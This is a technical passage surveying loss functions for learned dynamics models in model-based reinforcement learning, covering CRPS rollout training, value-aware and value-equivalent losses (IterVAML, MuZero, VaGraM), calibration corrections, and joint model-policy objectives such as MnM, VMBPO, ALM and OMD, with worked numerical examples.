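Longer rollouts can work if the loss limits the influence of large errors. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, trained the same network with different losses to separate the effect of the loss from that of the model. Besides the usual likelihood, they used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a predicted distribution P and an observed value $y$, it is

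$$\mathbb{E}\,|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent samples from P. The penalty grows in proportion to a large error, not to its square. If a Gaussian prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 and misses by ten standard deviations, the gradient of the likelihood loss with respect to the mean has size 100. The gradient of the CRPS never exceeds 1.

They tested the losses on recordings of the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that has to balance. The table gives median errors.

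| Score | Training predictions start from | One-step squared error | Error after 100 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, single steps | real states | 0.005 | 0.371 | 1.4 min |
| CRPS | real states | 0.005 | 0.200 | 2.0 min |
| Likelihood | the model's own states | 0.010 | 0.031 | 3.9 min |
| CRPS | the model's own states | 0.010 | 0.021 | 3.9 min |

Training on 40-step rollouts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) doubled the one-step error but cut the error after 100 steps by a factor of 18. The forecasts stayed stable for up to 700 steps. Most of the gain came from the rollouts, since the CRPS alone reduced the error by only about half.

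Brunzema and colleagues also tested the losses on 18 simulated systems, including 13 chaotic ones, where the model received the full state. Rollout training with the likelihood failed on every chaotic system because its gradients became infinite or undefined, while rollout training with the CRPS remained stable. But the CRPS also performed strongly on the simulated systems when every prediction started from a real state, so rollouts were less important than on the robot. This difference fits the linear theory if the robot's recorded state leaves out information needed to predict its motion, as Brunzema and colleagues think it probably does. They did not use any of the models for control, so it is unknown whether the robot would balance better.

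### Rollout training in video and latent world models

World models that predict video or image representations have the same problem at a larger scale, and some developers now include rollouts in training. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm version of V-JEPA 2, adds a rollout loss to its one-step loss. The rollout is only two steps long, so the gradient passes through just one of the model's own predictions. This avoids most of the computation and instability of long rollouts, but it exposes the model to errors from only one step.

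Self Forcing, a 2025 method by Xun Huang and colleagues for training video generators, has the generator produce a whole clip during training, conditioning each new part on the parts it has already generated. The loss compares the distribution of generated clips with a target distribution instead of comparing each frame with a recording. This avoids the difficulty in Talvitie's coin example, because a clip in which the coin lands tails and stays there is realistic even if it landed heads in the recording. But a realistic clip need not show the correct effect of an action, so this kind of loss suits video generation better than planning unless it also measures how the outcome depends on the actions.

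## Does training the model to predict values instead of states help?

Training a model to predict values helps mainly when the network is too small to predict the whole state, or when much of the state has no effect on reward. Otherwise, training it to predict states works about as well. Value-aware losses can become unstable while the value estimates are still poor, and in stochastic environments some of them give a wrong model a lower loss than the true one.

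### From the return error to a loss

The exact expression behind the simulation lemma already suggests what such a loss should measure. In it, the model's error at a given state and action affects the return only through the sum

$$\sum_{s'}\left(P^*(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right)\hat V^\pi(s')$$

This is the average value of the real next state minus the average value of the predicted one. A model can therefore move probability between states of equal value without changing the return. The L1 distance in the lemma counts such moves in full, as does likelihood.

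Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called likelihood training "an overkill" for this reason and proposed to minimise the difference in value directly. For a known value function V, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\left|\sum_{s'}\left(P^*(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right)V(s')\right|^2$$

The average is now over the training data and not over the current policy's occupancy, so this loss addresses the metric gap and leaves the distribution gap open. It also needs a value function, and the one in the exact expression belongs to the model that is still in training. Farahmand and colleagues avoided choosing one. They took the worst case over the set $\mathcal F$ of all value functions the planner can represent:

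$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\ \max_{V\in\mathcal F}\left|\sum_{s'}\left(P^*(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right)V(s')\right|^2$$

Likelihood training also keeps the value-aware loss small, because the difference in value is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest value. But that bound can be very loose. If $\mathcal F$ contains only constant functions, every model has a value-aware loss of zero, however large its KL divergence. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the largest difference equals the Wasserstein distance, as Kavosh Asadi and colleagues showed in 2018, so the loss again depends on distances between states. A smaller $\mathcal F$ can therefore let the model make more errors without increasing the value-aware loss.

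Wei and colleagues report that the worst-case loss led to smaller value errors and a higher return than likelihood in a small problem with a deliberately coarse model. With neural networks, however, the maximum inside that loss is very hard to compute.

A year later, Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, removed the maximum. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from the reward function and repeatedly computes

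$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^*(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s'),\qquad V_k(s)=\max_a Q_k(s,a)$$

Round $k$ uses the dynamics only to average one function, $V_k$, which the agent already has. So the model for that round only needs to get this one average right:

$$\min_P\ \sum_i\left|V_k(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V_k(s')\right|^2$$

IterVAML collects data, fits the model to $V_k$, runs one round of value iteration in the model to get $V_{k+1}$, then repeats. Farahmand proved that the fitted model's squared error is at most that of the best model in the class plus a term that shrinks with the number of samples $n$. This term shrinks at a rate between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$, depending on how complex the class is. The proof assumes fresh, independent data in every round.

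### A position and a lamp

Suppose the state consists of a position x and the brightness y of a lamp. The lamp affects neither the movement nor the reward, and the value is highest at x = 0:

$$V(x,y)=10-x^2$$

The real next state is x = 1, y = 0, with a value of 9. Three models predict it differently:

| | Predicted (x, y) | Squared state error | Predicted value | Squared value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
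| Model A | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 7.75 | 1.56 |
| Model B | (1.1, 3) | 9.01 | 8.79 | 0.04 |
| Model C | (−1, 0) | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Model A has by far the lowest squared state error, but model B has a lower value error than A. Value error ranks the two correctly for this task, because B predicts position five times as accurately and the lamp doesn't matter. If a network is too small to fit both variables, it is better for it to fit position and ignore the lamp, and only the value-aware loss allows this.

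Model C is less desirable because it predicts that the agent is on the wrong side of the goal. Its value error is still zero because the predicted and true positions have the same value. The wrong prediction does no harm as long as the agent uses only the value of the predicted state and the value function doesn't change.

### Which models count as equivalent?

In this example several quite different models have the same value error. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which models a planner cannot tell apart. Planning by values consists of updates of the form

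$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\right]$$

where the policy π picks the action and the model supplies the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this update gives the same result in both, for every policy and every function in the sets.

For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state C with probability ½ each, and never to state B. A function with values 0, 1 and 2 at A, B and C then has a true average of 1. A model that gives A and C probability p each, and B the rest, also gives an average of 1, whatever p is. All of these models are therefore equivalent for this function, from the true one (p = ½) to one that always predicts B (p = 0). A second function, with values 0, 1 and 4, has a true average of 2 and an average of 1 + 2p under the model, so only p = ½ matches both averages.

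Every new function adds one linear equation for the transition probabilities of each action, unless it is a weighted sum of earlier functions, in which case it adds nothing. With as many independent functions as there are states, the equations have only one solution, the true model. The policies matter because an action that none of them takes is never tested. One policy per action is enough to cover them all. For m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues show that the set of equivalent models has a dimension of at most

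$$|S|\left(|S||A|-mk\right)$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A model with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free probabilities. With two policies, five functions leave at most 100 of them undetermined, and ten leave none.

Requiring a model to be correct for every value function amounts to requiring the true model, so it offers no advantage over likelihood training. Training on values helps when the model can't represent the environment fully and has to be correct for only some value functions. Grimm and colleagues tested this by limiting the rank of the model's transition matrices, or of its network layers, and training on data from random actions. Value-equivalent models led to better policies than likelihood models in a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling ball, and cartpole. In the first two tasks, the advantage was especially large when the rank was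 tightly limited.

This still leaves open which functions to choose. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses only functions that are the value function of some policy. A model is properly value equivalent if every policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the real environment. In the lamp example, some arbitrary functions depend on y, so matching them would require the model to learn how the lamp behaves. The value of a policy that ignores the lamp does not depend on y, so a model that has to match only the values of such policies can predict any behavior for the lamp.

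Even when all policies are included, the set of properly equivalent models generally contains models other than the true one. Yet the 2021 paper proves that a policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment. One such model of the four rooms lets the agent move diagonally, which is impossible in the real grid, but still gives every policy its correct value.

The guarantee requires correct values for every deterministic policy, because any policy left out could be the best one. A problem with 100 states and 2 actions has about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, so a practical algorithm can cover only the few it has tried.

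### MuZero and TD-MPC2

The best-known application is MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020. It learns a latent model, one that predicts an internal representation of the state and never reconstructs the observation.

1. Take a recorded stretch of play and encode its first observation as a latent state $z_t^0$.
2. Roll the model forward K steps with the recorded actions, which gives $z_t^1,\dots,z_t^K$.
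3. Predict a reward and a value from each of these latent states.
4. Compare the rewards with the recorded ones, and the values with targets built from later recorded rewards.

In the simplified form that Grimm and colleagues analyse in the 2021 paper, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(V_{t+k}-v(z_t^k)\right)^2+\left(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_t^k)\right)^2$$

$$V_{t+k}=r_{t+k}+\gamma\,r_{t+k+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+k+n-1}+\gamma^n v(z_{t+k+n}^0)$$

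The real system predicts a distribution over reward and value levels, as well as the actions its tree search will choose. The gradient passes through the encoder, the model and the value network together.

Recorded rewards have an advantage over latent states as targets because they don't depend on the encoder. All models therefore "speak the same language", as Jiang puts it, whereas a latent model can make its own next latent state easier to predict by discarding information.

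Grimm and colleagues prove, under a smoothness assumption on the value errors, that a constant multiple of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence. The result covers only the agent's current policy, so they stored some past policies with their value functions and added a loss for each. This improved the median score across 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount.

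MuZero matched its superhuman predecessor, AlphaZero, in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set records on Atari. Ye and colleagues (2021) later added a loss on the latent states so that the agent could learn Atari games from much less play, and Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) designed a version for stochastic environments.

Nicklas Hansen and colleagues developed TD-MPC (2022) and TD-MPC2 (2023) for robots and other continuous control tasks. Their model learns to predict rewards, values and the next latent state together. To act, the agent runs model-predictive control over a short horizon and adds the learned value of the last predicted state to the predicted rewards. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC2, using one set of hyperparameters for 104 control tasks, substantially outperformed Dreamer-v3, a leading system that trains its policy on simulated rollouts. When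 a single TD-MPC2 agent trained on 80 tasks at once, larger networks earned higher returns. Training on those tasks first also almost doubled the agent's performance after fine-tuning on new tasks.

These systems also differ from their rivals in architecture and planning, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of the value loss. In *λ-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) tested that effect on three simulated robots by training latent models with MuZero's loss, with IterVAML's, or with neither. The baseline with neither kept only the loss on latent states. On the walker and a four-legged robot, the value-aware losses made no decisive difference. On the humanoid, the hardest of the three, both gave clearly higher returns than the baseline. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss also helped consistently on the two easier robots, but on the humanoid the agent did no better than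 random actions with any of the losses.

The same study explains some of IterVAML's earlier failures. The agents did better with a latent space, whichever loss they used, and IterVAML diverged completely on high-dimensional tasks when it had neither a latent space nor the loss on latent states.

Some newer models don't use values. V-JEPA 2, the robot-arm model from earlier sections, receives its goal as an image at planning time. It isn't trained for a single task, so there is no single value function for the loss to use.

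### Unstable training when the values are wrong

Model C in the lamp example shows a problem with the plain value-aware loss. Suppose the agent discovers an obstacle on the left, and the value at x = −1 falls from 9 to 2. Model C's squared value error rises from 0 to 49, although neither the model nor the real dynamics has changed.

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identify two causes of such jumps. The first is that an agent learns its value function from the states it has visited, so the values of all other states are more or less arbitrary. A flexible model can predict one of those states and still match the target value by accident, but the match disappears when the value function changes. The second is that the loss has many local minima, so the model may get stuck in the wrong one when further training has to correct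 the prediction.

They demonstrated this on a pendulum. They first trained a model-free agent on the task and saved its value function every 200 steps. They then trained dynamics models against each saved value function in turn, so that a bad model could not corrupt the values. A linear model remained stable, but a network with 16 hidden units fitted the first value function well and then diverged rapidly once the value function changed. Its predictions had settled outside the range of states the pendulum can reach.

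Adding an ordinary squared-error term with a weight of 0.01 made IterVAML work on pendulum swing-up, but it still did much worse than likelihood training on cartpole.

### Weighting state errors by the value gradient

Their own remedy, VaGraM, goes back to predicting states, but weights the error in each variable by how steeply the value changes with it. It starts from a first-order approximation around the real next state:

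$$V(\hat s)-V(s')\approx\nabla V(s')\cdot(\hat s-s')$$

This uses the value function only at recorded states, where the agent has trained it. Squaring the right-hand side would give a loss, but one with a serious gap, since errors in different variables can cancel. With a gradient of (2, 1), an error of (1, −2) costs nothing, and neither does an error of (100, −200). The approximation is useless that far from the real state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore replace the square of the sum with a sum of squares, which, times the number of variables, is an upper bound on it:

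$$\sum_i\left(f_\theta(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\right)^\top\operatorname{diag}\left(\nabla V(s'_i)\right)^2\left(f_\theta(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\right)$$

The loss weights each variable's squared error by the squared slope of the value function in that variable's direction. If no slope is exactly zero, only predicting the real next state gives zero loss.

In the lamp example, the gradient at the real next state is (−2, 0), so the weights are 4 for the position and 0 for the lamp. Model A's loss is 1, model B's is 0.04 and model C's is 16. B still ranks above A, and C now ranks last.

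The gradient must be squared. The formula in the survey by Wei and colleagues omits the square, which would give the position a weight of −2, so training would reward the model for getting the position wrong.

Voelcker and colleagues replaced MBPO's likelihood loss with VaGraM and tested both losses on the one-legged hopper, with 16 runs per setting. With MBPO's usual networks, four hidden layers of 200 units, both reached a return of about 3,200. They then tried smaller networks, with three or two layers of 64 units. Performance with the likelihood loss fell quickly as the networks shrank, and with two layers the hopper could not stay upright even for a short time. VaGraM kept almost all of its performance.

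The loss may not explain the whole difference, because MBPO's networks predict a distribution while VaGraM's predict a single state. In a separate test, small single-state networks trained on plain squared error led to much higher reward than the probabilistic ones, although long training made them unstable. VaGraM was still consistently better than both.

They also added variables to the hopper's state that had complicated dynamics but were irrelevant to the task. Adding five did little harm to either method. As the number grew, likelihood training wasted more capacity on them, and with 15, VaGraM performed much better. With 20, neither method reliably kept the hopper upright. VaGraM can ignore a variable only once the value function has learned to ignore it, and there was too little data to learn this for so many variables.

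With full-sized networks, VaGraM has no advantage on other robots. It matches likelihood training on half-cheetah and the walker and is unstable on the four-legged ant, according to results that Voelcker and colleagues corrected after finding a bug in their code. The ant's value gradients vary enormously between data points, so a few transitions can dominate the loss even though VaGraM clips the largest 5% of gradients. Normalising the networks removed the instability on the ant but lowered returns on the other two robots. Likelihood training is therefore the safer choice when the network is large enough and the state contains few distractions.

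### Two problems where reward prediction fails

MuZero's loss avoids some of these difficulties because its targets contain real rewards. But Jiang constructs two small problems in which predicting rewards over several steps selects a wrong model, or fails to reject one. He uses a simplified loss that rolls the model out to the end of the episode with the recorded actions and compares only the rewards.

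The first problem lasts two steps. Whatever the agent does first, it lands in state A or state C with probability ½ each. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A wrong model predicts that the agent always lands in a third state, B, where either action earns ½. The data come from random actions.

| | Predicted reward at step 2 | Expected squared error | Predicted return of the best policy |
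|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0 or 1, at random | ½ | 1 |
| Wrong model | always ½ | ¼ | ½ |

The true model has a higher loss because it draws A or C independently of which one was recorded. Half the time it draws the other state and is off by a full point. The wrong model is always off by half a point, so its average loss is lower. More data cannot change this. The wrong model then undervalues the best policy, which goes left in A and right in C, because it predicts B, where the policy has no A or C to react to.

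The trouble comes from replaying fixed actions without looking at the states in between. A one-step value-aware loss could distinguish the two models if it used the best policy's values, which are 1 in A and C but ½ in B. The true model would then have an error of 0 and the wrong one an error of ¼. Under the random policy that collected the data, all three states have value ½, so both models would have the same error. Whether the loss distinguishes the models therefore depends on which policy's values it uses, as in the theory of value equivalence.

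Jiang's second problem has no randomness. An episode lasts H steps, each with a choice of left or right. In reality, only the last choice matters, and it earns 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model tracks the whole sequence of actions, and its predictions are correct except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right every time.

Random data reveal the error only if an episode contains H steps to the right in a row, which has a probability of (½)^H. At H = 20 that is about one in a million, so a dataset of 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of containing one. The data otherwise cover the environment very well, since every real state occurs in every episode and the agent takes both actions there equally often. Likelihood training on the states would expose the wrong model after a single step to the right, because the model predicts a state that the data do not contain. But a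 latent model can keep the action history in its internal state, where no recorded observation contradicts it.

An agent that keeps collecting data would soon correct this error. Expecting 100, it would go right every time in the next episode and record a reward of 0. An offline agent cannot test the prediction this way. Even online, a model can contain many such errors, and the agent may need a separate trial to discover each one.

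### Corrections for random environments

Jiang uses these examples to show which assumptions make the loss safe, and does not reject it altogether. In deterministic environments, a model trained with the loss on unlimited data predicts the correct rewards for every action sequence. Jiang also cites work by Yi Tian and colleagues (2023) suggesting that the loss can be justified in linear systems with Gaussian noise, partial measurements and a quadratic cost.

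Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace the failure in random environments to an extra variance term. If the loss compares the value of one sampled prediction $\hat s$ with the value of the recorded next state $s'$, its expectation splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left(V(\hat s)-V(s')\right)^2=\left(\mathbb{E}V(\hat s)-\mathbb{E}V(s')\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}V(\hat s)+\operatorname{Var}V(s')$$

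Only the first part measures a mistake. The second penalises a model for being random, even if the environment is equally random. The third comes from the environment and is the same for all models. With Jiang's rewards, the true model's loss of ½ splits into 0 + ¼ + ¼, and the wrong model's loss of ¼ splits into 0 + 0 + ¼.

The middle term is easy to remove, because an agent can sample its own model as often as it likes. Voelcker and colleagues draw at least two predictions, estimate the variance of their values and subtract it. With exactly two predictions, whose values are $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a recorded next state of value $v$, the corrected loss simplifies to

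$$(v_1-v)(v_2-v)$$

The correction gives both models a loss of ¼ on the rewards in Jiang's example. This removes the wrong model's unfair advantage, but minimizing the loss still doesn't rule out that model, because both models predict the same average reward for any fixed sequence of actions.

A second bias affects MuZero's value function, which trains on the same loss as the model. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 0, or state C, worth 2, and the model predicts this perfectly. When the model samples A, the recorded next state is C half the time, so the loss pulls the value of A towards 2. If the value function trained on this loss alone, both values would end up at 1. Subtracting the variance doesn't fix this, because it only makes the average over A and C correct. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the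 value function with ordinary value learning, from real or simulated transitions.

Another option is to use a deterministic model. Both *λ-models* and the 2025 paper prove that such a model can predict the right average value one step ahead even in a random environment, provided that the dynamics, encoder and value function are continuous and the state space is connected. For example, if the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, the average is 1, and some state must be worth 1, so the model can predict that state. This supports the common practice of using deterministic latent models, though it doesn't guarantee that training will find such a model.

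But the auxiliary loss on latent states pulls a deterministic model towards the average next representation, whose value can differ from the average value of the possible next states. In the lamp example, if the next position is −1 or 1 at random, the average position is 0, which has a value of 10, while the average value of the two positions is 9. The two values always match only if the value function is a linear function of the representation plus a constant.

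The size of these effects varies in tests. In *λ-models*, Voelcker and colleagues added noise to the humanoid's actions. Small amounts did little harm. At the highest noise level, MuZero's loss no longer outperformed the baseline without values, while IterVAML's return dropped less sharply. They attribute this to the bias in MuZero's value learning. That explanation is uncertain because the networks followed TD-MPC's deterministic design, and the 2025 paper lists MuZero's loss as sound for deterministic models.

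The later study tested the correction more directly. On small, randomly generated problems (1,000 for each setting), the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error in the values, except where the environment was almost deterministic. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoids but made little difference on simulated dogs.

The same experiments gave mixed evidence on whether a model should be stochastic. The best humanoid results came from a deterministic model with an IterVAML-style loss. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no noise. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors. IterVAML's loss, which earlier work had found unstable, stayed stable even without an auxiliary loss for predicting the next latent state, but without that auxiliary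 loss the agent learned almost nothing on the humanoid tasks.

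## Can the model and the policy be trained on one objective?

In principle, the model and the policy can be trained on one objective. On small problems, agents with a shared objective do better than agents with separate ones, especially when the model is too small to describe its environment. On simulated robots, however, the methods researchers use drop or approximate important parts of the shared objective, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from sharing it.

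The value-aware losses in the last section change only how the model is trained. The policy still maximises the return that the model predicts, even where the prediction is wrong. A joint objective changes how both the model and the policy are trained.

### A lower bound that both can raise

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatched No More*, derived a quantity that never exceeds the real return and that both the model and the policy can raise. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory τ when the policy acts in the real environment, and $q(\tau)$ its probability when the same policy acts in the model. Weighting each simulated trajectory by $p/q$ turns an average over simulations into a real average. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

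$$\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[R(\tau)\right]=\log\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}R(\tau)\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log R(\tau)+\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

The policy's action probabilities appear in both $p$ and $q$ and cancel, so the ratio depends only on the dynamics. For a discounted sum of positive rewards, similar steps give the bound

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}_q\sum_{t}\gamma^t\left[(1-\gamma)\log r(s_t,a_t)+\log\frac{P^*(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right]+\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

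where $P^*$ is the real environment and $P$ the model, as before. The first term favours high rewards, and the second penalises transitions that are more common in the model than in reality. Unlike in TOM, the method that weights single transitions, the policy and the model both train on both terms.

Suppose a single action earns 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the real return is 2. The table shows the bound converted from a logarithm back to a return.

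| Model's probability of earning 3 | Return predicted by the model | Lower bound on the real return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 2 | 1.73 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100% | 3 | 1.5 |

The bound is highest for a model that is somewhat too optimistic. That model overestimates the return, but the policy trains on the modified reward, which corrects for the optimism. With more optimism, the penalty for unrealistic transitions outweighs the gain in reward. If the real transitions are deterministic, predicting any other outcome has an infinite penalty, so the best model is the true one.

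Over many steps, the bound can stay below the real return even with the best model. Eysenbach and colleagues also give a more complex bound that closes this gap, but the best model for it may need to depend on the whole trajectory, and they have no algorithm for maximising this bound.

### Estimating the mismatch with a classifier

The agent doesn't know the real transition probabilities in the bound, so Mismatched No More (MnM) estimates the ratio:

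1. Take a recorded state and action, and let the model predict a next state.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the real next state from the predicted one. As in TOM, C/(1−C) estimates the ratio, where C is the classifier's probability that a transition is real.
3. Train the model to predict next states that have a high value and that the classifier mistakes for real ones.
4. Train the policy inside the model on the modified reward, which includes the logarithm of the estimated ratio.

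At C = 0.2, for example, the ratio is 0.25, which lowers the reward by about 1.4. Steps 1 to 3 resemble a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to fool a classifier, except that the model is also trained to produce high values. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal.

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested the idea in grid worlds. In one, random noise often pushes the agent off course. The optimistic model made this noise more likely to push the agent towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one that used the correct dynamics. For this test they computed the optimistic model from the true dynamics, so the result shows that optimism can speed up exploration but not that an agent can learn such a model from data.

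In another grid, the model had to use the same dynamics for all the cells in each 3 × 3 block, which was too coarse to represent the obstacles. Without the classifier term, the policy tried to go through a wall. With it, the policy avoided the area where the model was wrong and reached the goal.

The same term hurt performance in the robot experiments because it steers the agent away from transitions that the model predicts badly, and an agent that is still collecting data needs to explore those. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed it from the policy's reward in these experiments and called the result MnM-approx. The model is still trained to fool the classifier and reach high-value states, but the policy maximises ordinary reward inside the model, as in MBPO, so the two no longer share an objective.

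MnM-approx performed about as well as MBPO on three standard locomotion tasks. On four tasks with a robotic claw, where contact makes the dynamics hard to predict, it outperformed MBPO on all four and the model-free SAC on two. On one of the claw tasks, it also outperformed methods that train the model with a value-aware loss or a likelihood loss weighted by value.

The likely reason is the GAN-like training of the model. In the first version of the paper, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) removed the components one at a time and found that most of the benefit came from this training. The optimism and the modified reward had little effect, which they attributed to the tasks being nearly deterministic. The robot results therefore support GAN-like model training more than a joint objective.

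### Why VMBPO maximised an upper bound

Yinlam Chow and colleagues had already trained a model and a policy on one objective in 2020. Their method, VMBPO, is almost the same as MnM but leaves the reward as it is instead of taking its logarithm. With the best possible model, its objective becomes

$$\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\eta R}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}_p[R]+\frac{\eta}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p[R]$$

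where η is a positive setting. The left-hand side is never below the real expected return. One way to see this is that a model equal to the real environment has no mismatch penalty and scores exactly the expected return, so the best model must score at least as much.

The variance term makes the agent seek risk. In the example with rewards of 1 and 3, the average reward is 2, but VMBPO's score at η = 1 is 2.43, so the agent would choose this gamble over a certain reward of 2.2. Eysenbach and colleagues confirmed this in a three-state problem, where VMBPO preferred a windy state with a slightly higher reward but a lower return, and MnM did not.

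Whether this matters on robots is less clear. Wei and colleagues report that VMBPO outperformed both MBPO and SAC on six simulated robots in the original VMBPO paper. In the MnM paper, by Eysenbach and colleagues, MnM-approx beat VMBPO but only matched MBPO, which implies that MBPO is better than VMBPO. Eysenbach and colleagues copied VMBPO's curves from the original paper but ran MBPO themselves, so differences between the two versions of MBPO may explain the conflict.

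### ALM and the latent version

Ghugare and colleagues extended the approach to latent models in *Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022). Their method, ALM, trains an encoder, a latent model and a policy together. Its mismatch term is

$$\log\frac{E(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})}{P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)}$$

where $E$ is the encoder's distribution over latent states $z$. In MnM, the model has to match an environment that nobody can change. In ALM, the encoder and the latent model can both adjust, so the encoder learns a representation that is easy to predict. It can't discard everything, though, because the policy would then have nothing to act on and would earn little reward.

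The latent model learns to predict the encodings of real observations, so it isn't biased towards high values as MnM's model is. Wei and colleagues think this probably makes it less tied to one task. They report that ALM clearly outperformed SAC and a likelihood-based latent method on five simulated robots after 200,000 steps, a fifth of the usual training. ALM performed worse without the mismatch term, although MnM performed better on robots when the term was left out of the policy's reward. *Simplifying Model-based RL* leaves open whether any tasks would benefit from an optimistic latent space.

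### Differentiating through the agent's solution

A more direct approach is to ask how a small change in the model would change the agent's performance in the real environment, and to adjust the model accordingly. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, call their version Optimal Model Design, or OMD. It is a problem with two levels:

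$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{real}}\big(w^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\theta)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{model}}(\theta,w)$$

At the inner level, the agent learns action values, with parameters $w$, from transitions that the model generates. At the outer level, it adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that these values also fit real transitions. Both losses are Bellman errors, which measure how far an action's value is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

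The difficulty is that $w^*$ is the result of a whole learning process. The implicit function theorem gives its derivative without going back through that process. Take an environment with one state and one action, and let the model's only parameter be the reward θ it predicts. The value $w$ in the model satisfies $w=\theta+\gamma w$, or

$$f(\theta,w)=w-\theta-\gamma w=0$$

If θ changes slightly, $w$ has to change too, so that $f$ stays at zero. The two effects on $f$ must cancel:

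$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,d\theta+\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,dw=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{dw}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, raising the predicted reward by 0.01 at every step raises the value by 1. Calculating this rate of change requires only the final value and the condition it satisfies, regardless of how many rounds of learning produced that value. Multiplying the rate by the slope of the real Bellman error with respect to $w$ gives the gradient for the model.

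With a neural network, $\partial f/\partial w$ becomes a matrix. Nikishin and colleagues use a small value network for cartpole with 1,282 parameters, so the matrix has about 1.6 million entries, and it may have no inverse. They replace the inverse with the identity matrix, which in the example gives a derivative of 1 instead of 100. The sign is still right, but with many parameters the gradient's direction can be wrong as well as its size. They also take only one inner learning step per model update, although the theorem assumes an exact solution. Neither shortcut noticeably reduced returns in cartpole, but Nikishin and colleagues have no theory that explains why.

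Nikishin and colleagues varied the width of the model's two hidden layers from 1 to 12 units and found that OMD earned higher returns than likelihood training when capacity was limited. In one run with a single unit per layer, OMD reached the maximum return of 500, although its model predicted a nearly constant cart velocity and unrealistic positions. The likelihood-trained model of the same size followed the changes in velocity but led to much lower returns. OMD's squared prediction error was even higher than that of an untrained network.

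OMD also coped better when the state included 16 to 512 added variables of pure noise. A value-equivalent model, trained on a fixed set of policies and functions, failed no matter how many were added. Results on half-cheetah were similar.

In the cartpole tests, however, the value network kept its 32 units per layer, and OMD's outer loss is the loss an ordinary model-free agent minimises directly. The paper compares OMD only with other ways of training a model. A comparison with a model-free agent would show how much a one-unit model contributes.

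Nikishin and colleagues also prove that if the Bellman error is at most ε for every state and action, the action values are off by at most ε/(1−γ). The corresponding bound for likelihood training has a factor of 1/(1−γ)². For a given model, the two bounds can be equal, because a small error in the transition probabilities can cause a Bellman error larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ). OMD's advantage is that it reduces the Bellman error directly.

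In its original form, OMD maximises the real return at the outer level. Nikishin and colleagues switched to the Bellman error for larger problems because this needed fewer samples. The optimal value function minimises this error, but among imperfect value functions, the one with the lowest error may not give the highest return. So some mismatch remains, now between value error and return.

Other methods differentiate through the planner, and Wei and colleagues describe two of them. TreeQN, from 2018, builds a short look-ahead search into the value network. Searching three steps ahead instead of one helped in a box-pushing task but made no visible difference on Atari. A differentiable version of the cross-entropy method, by Amos and Yarats, matched an early version of Dreamer on two simulated robots while using about a tenth as much real data.

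### Splitting the return gap exactly

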